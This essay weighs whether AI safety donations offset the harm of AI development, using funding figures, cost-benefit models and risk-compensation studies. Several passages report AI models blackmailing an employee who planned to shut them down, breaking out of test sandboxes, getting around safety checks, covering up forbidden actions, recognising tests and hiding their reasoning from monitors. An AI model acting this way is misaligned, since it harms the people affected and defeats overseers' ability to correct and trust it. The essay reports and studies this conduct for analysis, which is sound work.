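The other route, through investors, is still open. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion in November. Anthropic was raising about $79.4 billion from new shares and planned to raise another $26 billion from technology companies, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*. Together, these amounts are 7% of its valuation, near the bottom of the model's range.

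The valuation is about 34 times annualized revenue for January to September, close to the 36 of a year earlier. But this is another average, and nobody can measure what one more subscription adds when the valuation changes so quickly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that in October investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in about a week, after the company showed them some of its finances. If the answer is still $7, a dollar of revenue brings in about $0.49 from investors. Together with the $0.66, it causes about $1.15 of development.

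Total spending has grown too. Anthropic's operating costs for the first nine months of 2026 were about $34.5 billion, a pace of $46 billion a year. That is 70% of the model's forecast for the whole industry. If Anthropic accounts for a fifth to a third of frontier spending, the total is about $140 billion to $230 billion a year. The calculations below use $200 billion.

### Money for safety outside the companies

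The model's estimate of the safety budget was much too low. Manifund's figures total about $570 million from outside funders in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion, more than half of the 2026 total, but that sum covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to contribute $250 million. By November, it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, accounts for $200 million, and two other foundations for about $100 million each. These organisations also fund one another, so some money is counted twice.

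Many of these figures are plans or guesses. An earlier *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from the same year put Longview at $350 million, but by November the estimate was $200 million. Over the same period, the estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $30 million to $64 million.

Manifund also doesn't attempt a total for government funding, though it mentions the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has over £27 million from public, charitable and company sources, and a US programme that makes university awards of about $1.5 million each. Manifund leaves out Nvidia's promise of computing power worth $250 million over five years. Outside funding in 2026 could easily be a few hundred million dollars higher or lower than $1.85 billion.

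Funding for AI safety may soon be far higher. The technology news site TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, enough for $37 billion a year if they pay out a tenth annually. Only part of that would go to AI safety, and the total rises and falls with the value of AI companies.

The larger budget causes a problem for the subscription model, which defines the cost of cancelling all harm as 10 to 100 times what the safety community spends. If the cost stays at its original dollar amount, about $1.7 billion in the middle case, then outside funders already give enough to cancel the harm of the entire industry, which hardly anyone who works on AI safety believes. Keeping the multiple instead raises the cost to between $18.5 billion and $185 billion, simply because donors now give more.

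With the other inputs updated, the first choice gives a donation of about $0.01 per dollar of subscription and the second about $0.34. For a subscription of $240 a year, that is $2 or $81 a year. The highest values, with a valuation multiple of 34 and a full cost of $185 billion, give about $2.80 per dollar, or $675 a year.

| Input | Model of October 2025 | Late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation added by a dollar of revenue | $7, perhaps up to $36 | Average of $34 at Anthropic | Average measured, effect of one more dollar guessed |
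| Share of valuation raised from investors | 5% to 20% | 7% at Anthropic | Measured for one company's share sale |
| Revenue left for research and other costs | Left out | $0.66 per dollar at Anthropic | Estimated from published accounts |
| Industry spending per year | $66 billion | About $200 billion | Extrapolated from one company |
| Outside safety funding per year | $30 million to $100 million | About $1.85 billion | Funders' plans and some guesses |
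| Multiple of that funding needed to cancel all harm | 10 to 100 | Unknown | Guess |

Better accounts have improved most of the rows, but the last row matters most. Filling it in requires knowing how much risk a given amount of safety work removes, which no one can learn from a company's accounts.

### How much of a salary

The offset is harder to calculate for an employee, who contributes skill rather than money. In 2026 a safety researcher at OpenAI proposed that people in similar jobs pledge not to work on capabilities. Another participant in the discussion suggested that employees could instead donate part of their pay to offset the harm they do, and asked what share would be enough, offering possible answers from 1% to more than 200%.

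One person guessed that an offset would require donating about 100% of salary on average, with large differences between jobs. They reasoned that a unit of safety work does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capability research does harm, but that safety work is hard to buy. If money bought both equally well, 5% of salary would be enough. The 100% figure is right only if a donated dollar buys a twentieth as much safety work as a dollar of salary buys capability research.

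Both numbers are guesses, and the answer is very sensitive to them. In a separate discussion, someone suggested that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capability researchers, but thought that 10 was not a crazy figure either. Assuming the same difficulty in buying safety work, a ratio of 100 implies giving 20% of a salary, and a ratio of 10 implies giving 200%.

The person who asked the question favoured 10% from everyone. They believed the world spends about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and that such a pledge would reduce the ratio to about 10 to 1. The first figure looks out of date, since $200 billion is roughly 110 times the outside funding expected in 2026, and counting companies' own safety spending would lower the ratio further. The second would be right only if companies spent all their money on salaries. Compute and infrastructure made up more than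 half of Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026, so a tenth of its salaries would be less than a twentieth of its spending.

None of these estimates allows for replacement. If a capability researcher resigns, the company hires somebody else, so the harm the first person added is only the difference between their effect and their replacement's. That difference might be small for an ordinary engineer, but it could be large for someone whose ideas few others would have had. A percentage of salary is a poor guide to it in either case.

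Another objection in the discussion was that people who work on safety inside a developer and donate to similar work outside it are probably judging both by the same theory of what makes AI safe. If the theory is wrong, their work does more harm than they think and their donation does less good, so the offset falls short. They would do better to fund something that helps if their theory is wrong.

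### What a society should be willing to pay

Governments face the different question of how much risk reduction is worth buying. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, answers it using the methods that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. These agencies value a life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per head (about $85,000).

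Jones assumes a single 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. The risk that remains after spending an amount *x* is:

*risk = (1 − φ) × 1% + φ × 1% × e^(−αx)*

φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and α is how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets φ at one half and chooses α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. The main calculation gives no weight to future generations.

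Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years on reducing the risk. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

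The 15.8% looks too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Jones appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. If all ten years of cost are counted, even the first dollar of spending buys less than a dollar of benefit at these inputs.

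Even so, the case for spending more isn't weak, because the inputs are cautious. The first dollars would be worth spending if they were about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes, and they might be far more effective than that because today's budgets are so small. They would also be worth spending if the risk were 5%, the lower of the median answers that Jones quotes from a survey of AI researchers. Removing a 1% risk for the 340 million people in the United States is worth $34 trillion, so a $10 billion programme is worth its cost if it removes 1/3,400 of that risk. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more government spending on catastrophic risks, without any appeal to the distant future.

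In Jones's main case, a society that spends the recommended amount on safety still faces two thirds of the original risk, and half would remain however much it spent. If that is right, the industry as a whole can't offset the risk of extinction at any price. A single subscriber can still offset her own contribution to the risk, because her small donation goes towards the half that money can remove. Some people reject the idea of putting a price on extinction at all.

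### The bill for a developer

If Anthropic paid a share of the full cost in proportion to its spending, it would owe either $0.4 billion or $13 billion a year under the middle estimates above, and $43 billion under the highest. The highest figure nearly equals the company's total spending.

The subscriber can handle this uncertainty by overpaying. If $2 may be enough and $675 would cover the worst of these cases, she can give $675, or cancel if the chatbot isn't worth that much to her. A developer can't rely on overpaying. Even the $13 billion is seven times what all outside funders expect to give in 2026, and there may not be enough researchers or good projects to spend it on. Returns would fall as the money was spent, so an offset calculated from the returns on the next dollar would be too small. A developer that claims its safety budget makes up for the risks it adds therefore needs evidence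 of how much risk that budget removes at its current scale of spending.

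## What money spent on safety research buys

The third premise is that safety spending reduces the same kind of harm by at least as much as the payer adds. The money has to pay for researchers and compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. The researchers have to discover something, a developer has to use it in a model that people rely on, and the change has to make serious harm less likely. A donation can fail at any of these four steps. If each worked half the time, only a sixteenth of the money would reduce risk.

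### What money can buy quickly

Compute is easy to buy. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 standard tests using about 1,050 hours on a high-end chip. Renting the chip for that long probably costs a few thousand dollars. A donor could fund a hundred such studies if there were enough teams to run them.

Experienced safety researchers are scarce. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on taking AI models apart to see how they compute their answers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts a related line of work at 30 to 60. Outside funding for safety is set to more than triple in 2026, but the number of experienced researchers can't triple in a year. Some of the new money will raise salaries or move people between employers.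 Some will train newcomers, which is useful, but the benefits come later.

Time is even harder to buy. A lot of safety research involves studying the most capable current models or using them as assistants. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace each generation of models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with it. Hiring more people only partly makes up for this, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

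Anyone can pay to put questions to a commercial chatbot, but outsiders usually need the developer's permission to retrain it, so the most informative experiments tend to happen inside the companies. Outside money probably adds most where companies do too little. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they are likely to do too little exploratory research, because the costs come up front and rivals can copy the results. Developers already have commercial reasons to make small improvements to their own methods.

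### An expensive disappointment

Even good researchers with enough compute may not find what they were looking for. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is the clearest example. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a 2023 breakthrough in which researchers found that particular combinations of a model's artificial neurons represented particular concepts. Tens of millions of dollars went into the field. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on small research models were failing on real ones, and different teams were producing different maps of the same model. Lie detectors based on these maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

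In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and would concentrate on practical problems. Anthropic's team has moved the same way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

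Some of the money produced useful work. Lindsey's team now helps investigate why Claude, Anthropic's model, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take. But a donor who gave in 2023 expecting a working lie detector by 2025 would have badly overestimated how much harm her donation would offset.

### Training that worked

Other research has changed how models behave. In earlier tests, Anthropic had models act as an office assistant with access to a company's email. The emails showed that an employee was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary of its later work, *Teaching Claude why*.

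In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this. They retrained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amount of training text is given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| What the extra training examples showed | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
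|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| The model behaving well in dilemmas much like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The model advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because its examples look so little like the test. In them, the person asking has the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. The model trained this way also did best on a broader set of automated checks. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted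 through a later round of trial-and-error training.

Writing the winning examples took little money. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens for text from its newest model, so 3 million tokens would cost $120, and drafting and revising them would multiply that only a few times. Finding out which examples to write was the hard part. When Kutasov and colleagues left out one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. They found this by trying many variations on a model they could retrain at will, and the subscriber's donation could not have bought that access, though it could have paid for the text.

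Anthropic readily put these findings into practice and has applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It helped that they fit into training the company was already doing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which also trains models on text about well-behaved AIs, observes that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple and reduce capability only slightly. A donor who funds a method that makes models slower or less useful may therefore get a good paper without changing any product.

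### Where the training stops working

The same experiments show that a model can score well on a safety test and still misbehave elsewhere. Training on near-copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Anthropic used near-copies to train two commercial models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

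In December 2026, seven months after these results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its designers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found a few methods that carry over to new situations after trying others that don't. It suggests that someone paying for alignment training without knowing which method will be used should expect less than the best result in the table.

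### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic has also made progress on a problem closer to the break-ins of July 2026. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment meant to stop a model from reaching anything else. Anthropic built a deliberately weak sandbox and gave its models more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

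This is a large fall within one family of models, and it happened while the models were getting better at hacking. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding security flaws. So a lack of the skill needed to escape doesn't explain the fall.

But the newest models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) looks at a different set of tests, the company's automated audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

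If a model can recognise tests, its measured misbehaviour rate could be very misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. An overall misbehaviour rate of 3.1% would then mean a rate of 31% in the tests it mistook for real situations, not far below where Mythos 5 started. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour, since a model that believes nothing is at stake might break out more readily than it would in a real situation.

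Researchers used to check models partly by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Researchers may have to rely more on measuring activity inside the model, which gives interpretability another chance to be useful after disappointing results.

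### Why a better score is not a measured fall in risk

Even without the problem of suspicion, the difference between 39 and 3.1 wouldn't measure a reduction in catastrophic risk. Anthropic designed the tasks so that escaping was usually the only way to succeed, and ordinary work is rarely like that. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the model got around safety checks, or launched helper programs with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of cases. These behaviours differ from the ones in the sandbox test, but the gap between 21% and 0.01% shows that a test rate is a poor guide to the rate in use. Even a rate of 0.01% isn't necessarily reassuring, because it would still mean a hundred such cases in a million tasks.

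Expected harm also depends on how bad each failure is. Misuse of outside files fell by a factor of about 13 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If the newer model did 13 times as much work, or if each of its escapes could do 13 times as much damage, the expected harm would be unchanged. Other routes to catastrophe may also have stayed the same. If escapes made up a tenth of the total risk and that part fell by the same factor as the misuse score, the total would fall by about 9%.

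The blackmail test is even further from measuring catastrophe. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment science team as saying that it was meant to give policymakers something vivid enough to make the risk feel real. Kutasov and colleagues say that models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to pose a catastrophic risk. They hope that methods that work now will still work once models are that capable, but they acknowledge that this remains to be seen.

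Whether safety research can offset the harm from AI development depends partly on how AI fails. If failures become less harmful gradually as safety improves, each improvement prevents some harm. But safety might be closer to all or nothing, so that a system more capable than people either stays under control or doesn't. In that case, extra research matters a great deal if we are near the threshold between the two, and hardly at all if we are far from it. A funder can't tell from today's test scores which of these situations we are in.

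Test scores are only one input when Anthropic estimates catastrophic risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. The report acknowledges that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. It rates the risk "low" rather than giving a number. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the risk remains "low". The rating was also "low" before Mythos 5.2, so a sevenfold improvement in the sandbox score did not change it.

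The offset argument has good evidence that safety research can change how models behave, but no measurement of how much harm that research prevents per dollar.

### How safety research made chatbots saleable

Safety research may cause some harm as well as prevent it. Its contribution to capabilities, intended or not, is called a spillover. The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People pick the better answer from each of many pairs written by a model. A second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers then train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly.

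Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. They wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody knew how to write down as a formula, and they used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In early 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing a piece of text but bad at following instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original, which was more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic used RLHF the same year to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless, and lists it among its approaches to alignment, according to *What is Anthropic's alignment research agenda?*. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, in November 2022.

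RLHF made language models safer to use by teaching them to refuse some dangerous requests. It also turned them from a research curiosity into a product people pay $20 a month for. Some critics think it sped up the race between developers so much that it did more harm than good. Others reply that safety researchers needed to see what powerful AI would look like, and that it is hard to make models do what people want without also making them more useful.

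How much harm to count from a safety method also depends on when somebody else would have invented it. OpenAI and its rivals had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions. If they would have found a similar method three months later, the spillover is only that progress came three months sooner.

Researchers can work on the same topic with less spillover. The OpenAI researcher who proposed a pledge against capability research has avoided making RLHF work better and has studied how training goes wrong when a model learns to exploit mistakes in its scores.

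### Measuring safety apart from capability

If more capable models get better safety scores anyway, a developer can present ordinary progress as safety progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety tests allow this. They took 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and calculated the single combination that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. Then they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety tests.

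Many safety tests ranked models in much the same order as general capability did. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The correlation with capability was 82% for a test of moral knowledge, 81% for a test of avoiding common misconceptions, and 78% and 89% for two tests used in research on supervising very capable AI. It was 79% for a test of how well a model pleases the people it talks to, which researchers had used to measure alignment.

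Scores on three other tests, all of bias, correlated only weakly with capability. On a test of flattery the correlation was −67%, meaning that more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The choice of formula also mattered, because two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave correlations of 20% and 95.5% on the same questions.

The study gives funders a reason to check whether bigger models do better on a test anyway. If they do, paying to raise the score may only buy improvement that would have happened without the funding. But a high correlation doesn't show that the research made models more capable, and a test with a low correlation may still not measure anything important.

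Those models are old now, and newer studies have mixed results. Desai and colleagues found that scores on several kinds of safety test still correlate with capability, in models from both before and after October 2024. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same disagreement among tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. On one test, a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have beaten five of the 21 models. A study in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) tested six models in six environments and found that the ones that manipulated people most in one were hardly more likely to do so in another.

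Wang and colleagues found that in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, models that knew more tended to behave worse. This supports the value of Anthropic's work, because bigger models alone probably would not have produced the drop in blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues achieved.

None of these studies measures a spillover directly. That would require comparing how fast capabilities grow with and without a given piece of safety research, and no one can observe how fast they would have grown since 2017 without RLHF, for example.

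### Ten units of harm

A safety project that also speeds up capability research is worth less as an offset, and may even increase expected harm. Suppose a project removes 10 units of expected harm, but the capability research it speeds up adds back 5. A subscriber who wants to offset 20 units would then need to fund four such projects instead of two. If the project added back more than 10 units, funding it would do more harm than good.

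| Harm added by the spillover | Net harm removed per project | Projects needed to offset 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 14 | −4 | No number is enough |

With a spillover of 6, she has to pay two and a half times as much as she would with none. If she had calculated, without counting the spillover, that five cents of safety work offsets a dollar of development, the correct figure would be twelve and a half cents. With a spillover of 14, each project leaves the world worse off, so giving more only adds to the harm.

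Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, reaches a similar conclusion for a fund that taxes developers when they cooperate and spends the money on alignment research. In this mathematical model, part of the money speeds up learning about safety and the rest speeds up capabilities. If the capabilities share is small enough, the fund eventually makes it safe to release the technology that developers are racing to build. Above a critical share, a larger fund doesn't help. Kapelko proposes estimating the capabilities share from the correlations in *Safetywashing*, but they don't measure it. An 80% correlation between a safety test and capability doesn't mean that 80 cents of each dollar spent on improving the score went into capabilities.

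Besides speeding up AI progress, safety research may make misuse easier. Alignment gives the people in charge of a model more control over it, and some of those people may be dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and calls for research into ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving users such fine control. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people can deliberately misuse alignment methods, but opposes stopping the research, because badly aligned models already do harm and would do more as they gain autonomy. If a method makes AI less likely to escape control but more likely to serve a terrorist, it replaces one kind of harm with another. Premise 3 requires a reduction in the same kind of harm, so it may fail even if total harm falls.

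### When a spillover is worth accepting

The project in the middle row of the table is still a good one. A funder who refused to support any project with a spillover would give up the 4 units this one removes, and might have nothing better to fund.

She might also end up with research that nobody uses. Suppose a second project has no spillover but makes models less useful, so that there is only a 20% chance that developers will adopt it. It removes 2 units on average. The project with a spillover of 6 removes 4 if developers are certain to adopt it, and they may well be, because it improves their product. (Developers may also respond to safer models by pushing them further, which would reduce both figures.)

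A developer can sometimes also hold back the gains it doesn't want. While training Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited the model's progress at some skills that could speed up AI research, such as designing better language models. According to Help Net Security, the company says this didn't affect related abilities, such as writing software. An outside donor can't limit gains this way, because once a charity publishes a method, any developer can use it for any purpose.

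The middle row is hard to use in practice because the people best placed to estimate a spillover usually want to do the work. They know the technical details, but their careers and grants depend on the answer, and they can easily see the benefit of 10 and miss the spillover of 6. Some researchers therefore favour a deliberate bias against projects that might advance capabilities. That seems sensible where the estimated benefit is only a little larger than the estimated spillover. It would be harmful if it blocked work like the advice examples in *Teaching Claude Why*, which made the model behave much better and have no obvious use in making it more capable.

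## How developers respond when AI becomes safer

The fourth premise is that developers don't respond to safety work by taking more risk. Suppose the subscriber's donation pays for a method that halves the chance of a model escaping during a test. If developers carry on as before, there will be half as many escapes. But a developer that trusts the method may test more dangerous models or supervise them less, which would undo some of the benefit. Economists call this *risk compensation*, and much of the evidence on it concerns cars.

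### Seat belts and reckless driving

In 1966 the first US car-safety regulations required every vehicle to have seat belts and other safety devices. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that a research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the regulations, compared it with the actual rate and could find no benefit. There were more accidents, but they tended to do less harm, and the number of drivers who died stayed the same.

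Several later studies found a smaller response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but far too little to cancel the protection. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the US road-safety agency had estimated, and found no significant evidence of worse driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022), which extended the data to 2019, estimates that laws allowing police to stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%.

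Anderson and colleagues also looked at pedestrians and cyclists, who get no protection from a driver's belt but would suffer from worse driving. Most of their estimates show no increase in these deaths. But when they gave more weight to states with more people, several estimates showed deaths rising after a state replaced a weaker belt law with a stronger one.

However, Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006) studied individual drivers in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips. Peltzman now calls his 1975 research "a primitive piece of work", but says critics accept that people respond to safety rules and disagree only about how much.

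The evidence from cars suggests that risk compensation usually cancels part of a safety improvement and occasionally most of it. Developers might respond more strongly than drivers, because a reckless driver may die in the crash, whereas most of the people an AI system could harm are bystanders, like pedestrians.

### Crowding out

A donation can also fail through *crowding out*, where one funder's safety spending leads another, such as a developer, to spend less. If the subscriber's charity spends $1 million on testing models for biological risks, and a developer then cuts its own testing by $400,000, total spending on testing rises by only $600,000. If the developer keeps its budget but releases a more capable model because it trusts the charity's tests, that is risk compensation.

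A donor can limit crowding out by funding work that no developer would have done. This doesn't prevent risk compensation, because a developer can rely on a safety method no matter who paid for it.

Trammell (2024) points out in *Notes on risk compensation* that both effects depend on who acts last. Risk falls if a charity adds safety work after a developer has settled its plans, but if the charity goes first, the developer can adjust its plans in response. In practice everyone keeps adjusting after some delay, so a donation may reduce risk for a while and then lose its effect.

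### A lab that weighs capability against survival

Trammell's model leaves out crowding out to show how strong risk compensation can be on its own. People outside a lab do an amount *S* of safety work. The lab then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe. The probability that it is safe, which Trammell calls survival, is:

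*survival = e^(−C/S)*

More capability makes survival less likely, and more safety work makes it more likely at any given level of capability. The lab's utility is zero if there is a catastrophe and *C + k* if there isn't. The constant *k* is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab therefore chooses *C* to maximise:

*e^(−C/S) × (C + k)*

A small increase in *C* raises the second factor by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) for each unit added, and lowers the first by a proportion 1/*S*. The lab does best where the gain and the loss are equal:

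*C = S − k*

(If *S* is smaller than *k*, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain.) Putting this choice back into the first formula gives:

*survival = e^(−1 + k/S)*

As safety work increases, *k/S* gets smaller and survival becomes less likely. The table sets *k* at 1. In its last column, the lab cannot choose a capability above 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen, without a limit | Survival, without a limit | Survival if capability can't exceed 3 |
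|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the chance of survival would rise to 78% if the lab left its capability at 1. Instead, the lab triples its capability, and the chance of survival falls to 47%. Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in carrot farming, where carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. The improvement makes carrots cheaper, so people buy more of them, and if they think carrots can replace potatoes, they buy fewer potatoes.

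The lab's choice is rational by its own standards, because its expected utility rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Other people might also accept the higher risk if they shared fully in the gains. But an offset is meant to reduce the harm to other people, and this safety work has raised their risk of a catastrophe from 39% to 53%.

The result depends on *k*. If a lab considered life without AI as bad as a catastrophe (*k* = 0), the chance of survival would stay at 37% however much safety work anyone did. More safety work would make survival more likely only if the lab considered life without AI even worse than a catastrophe.

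A lab can also misjudge how safe its system is. If it believes twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *S* at 4 and *k* at 1, it picks a capability of 7, and the chance of survival drops from 47% to 17%.

### When there is little left to gain

Without a limit on capability, the lab can always gain by taking more risk. If capability is capped at 3, the lab reaches the cap once safety work, *S*, is 4, and any safety work beyond that goes entirely toward raising the chance of survival. Even then, *S* has to reach 6 before the chance of survival returns to 61%, its level when *S* was 2.

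Trammell thinks aviation followed a similar path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Early safety improvements therefore led to more deaths by making flying popular. Later ones made each flight much safer and provoked little extra recklessness, because taking more risks would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money on the ticket. Racing drivers have more to gain from taking risks, because going a little faster can win the race. Trammell says the evidence for a large compensation effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series.

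The effect on AI therefore depends on how much developers are holding back. In a comment on Trammell's post, one reader argued that developers weren't holding back much, and that the world might go "full steam ahead" until it got "death or glory". If so, developers wouldn't offset the benefits of safety work, because they would already be taking all the risk they could. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024, but expected more once AI systems offered enormous benefits at great risk, which is when safety improvements would most encourage developers to take more risk.

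### What competition adds

The lab in Trammell's model has no rivals, but *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for exploring a race between developers. Each developer chooses a point on a curve showing the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A developer that accepts more risk has a better product if it avoids a disaster. After a safety breakthrough, it can keep its current performance with less risk, or give up some of the added safety for better performance.

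An example with invented figures shows how a rival can affect a developer's choice. Two developers compete for a market, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its model's performance. Each can make a careful release, with a 2% chance of catastrophe, or a bold release, with twice the performance and a 3% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe would cost each developer 20 times the market's value.

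If both developers are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. Either could raise its chance to two thirds by being bold, which is worth about 0.17 of the market. But the extra 1% risk adds an expected loss of 0.2, so both stay careful, and the total risk is about 4%.

Then a breakthrough halves the risk of both kinds of release. A developer still gains 0.17 by being bold, but the expected loss from the extra risk is now only 0.1, so both become bold. Neither is more likely to win than before. Each now has a risk of 1.5%, and the total risk is about 3%. It would have been 2% if they had stayed careful, so becoming bold cancels half of the improvement.

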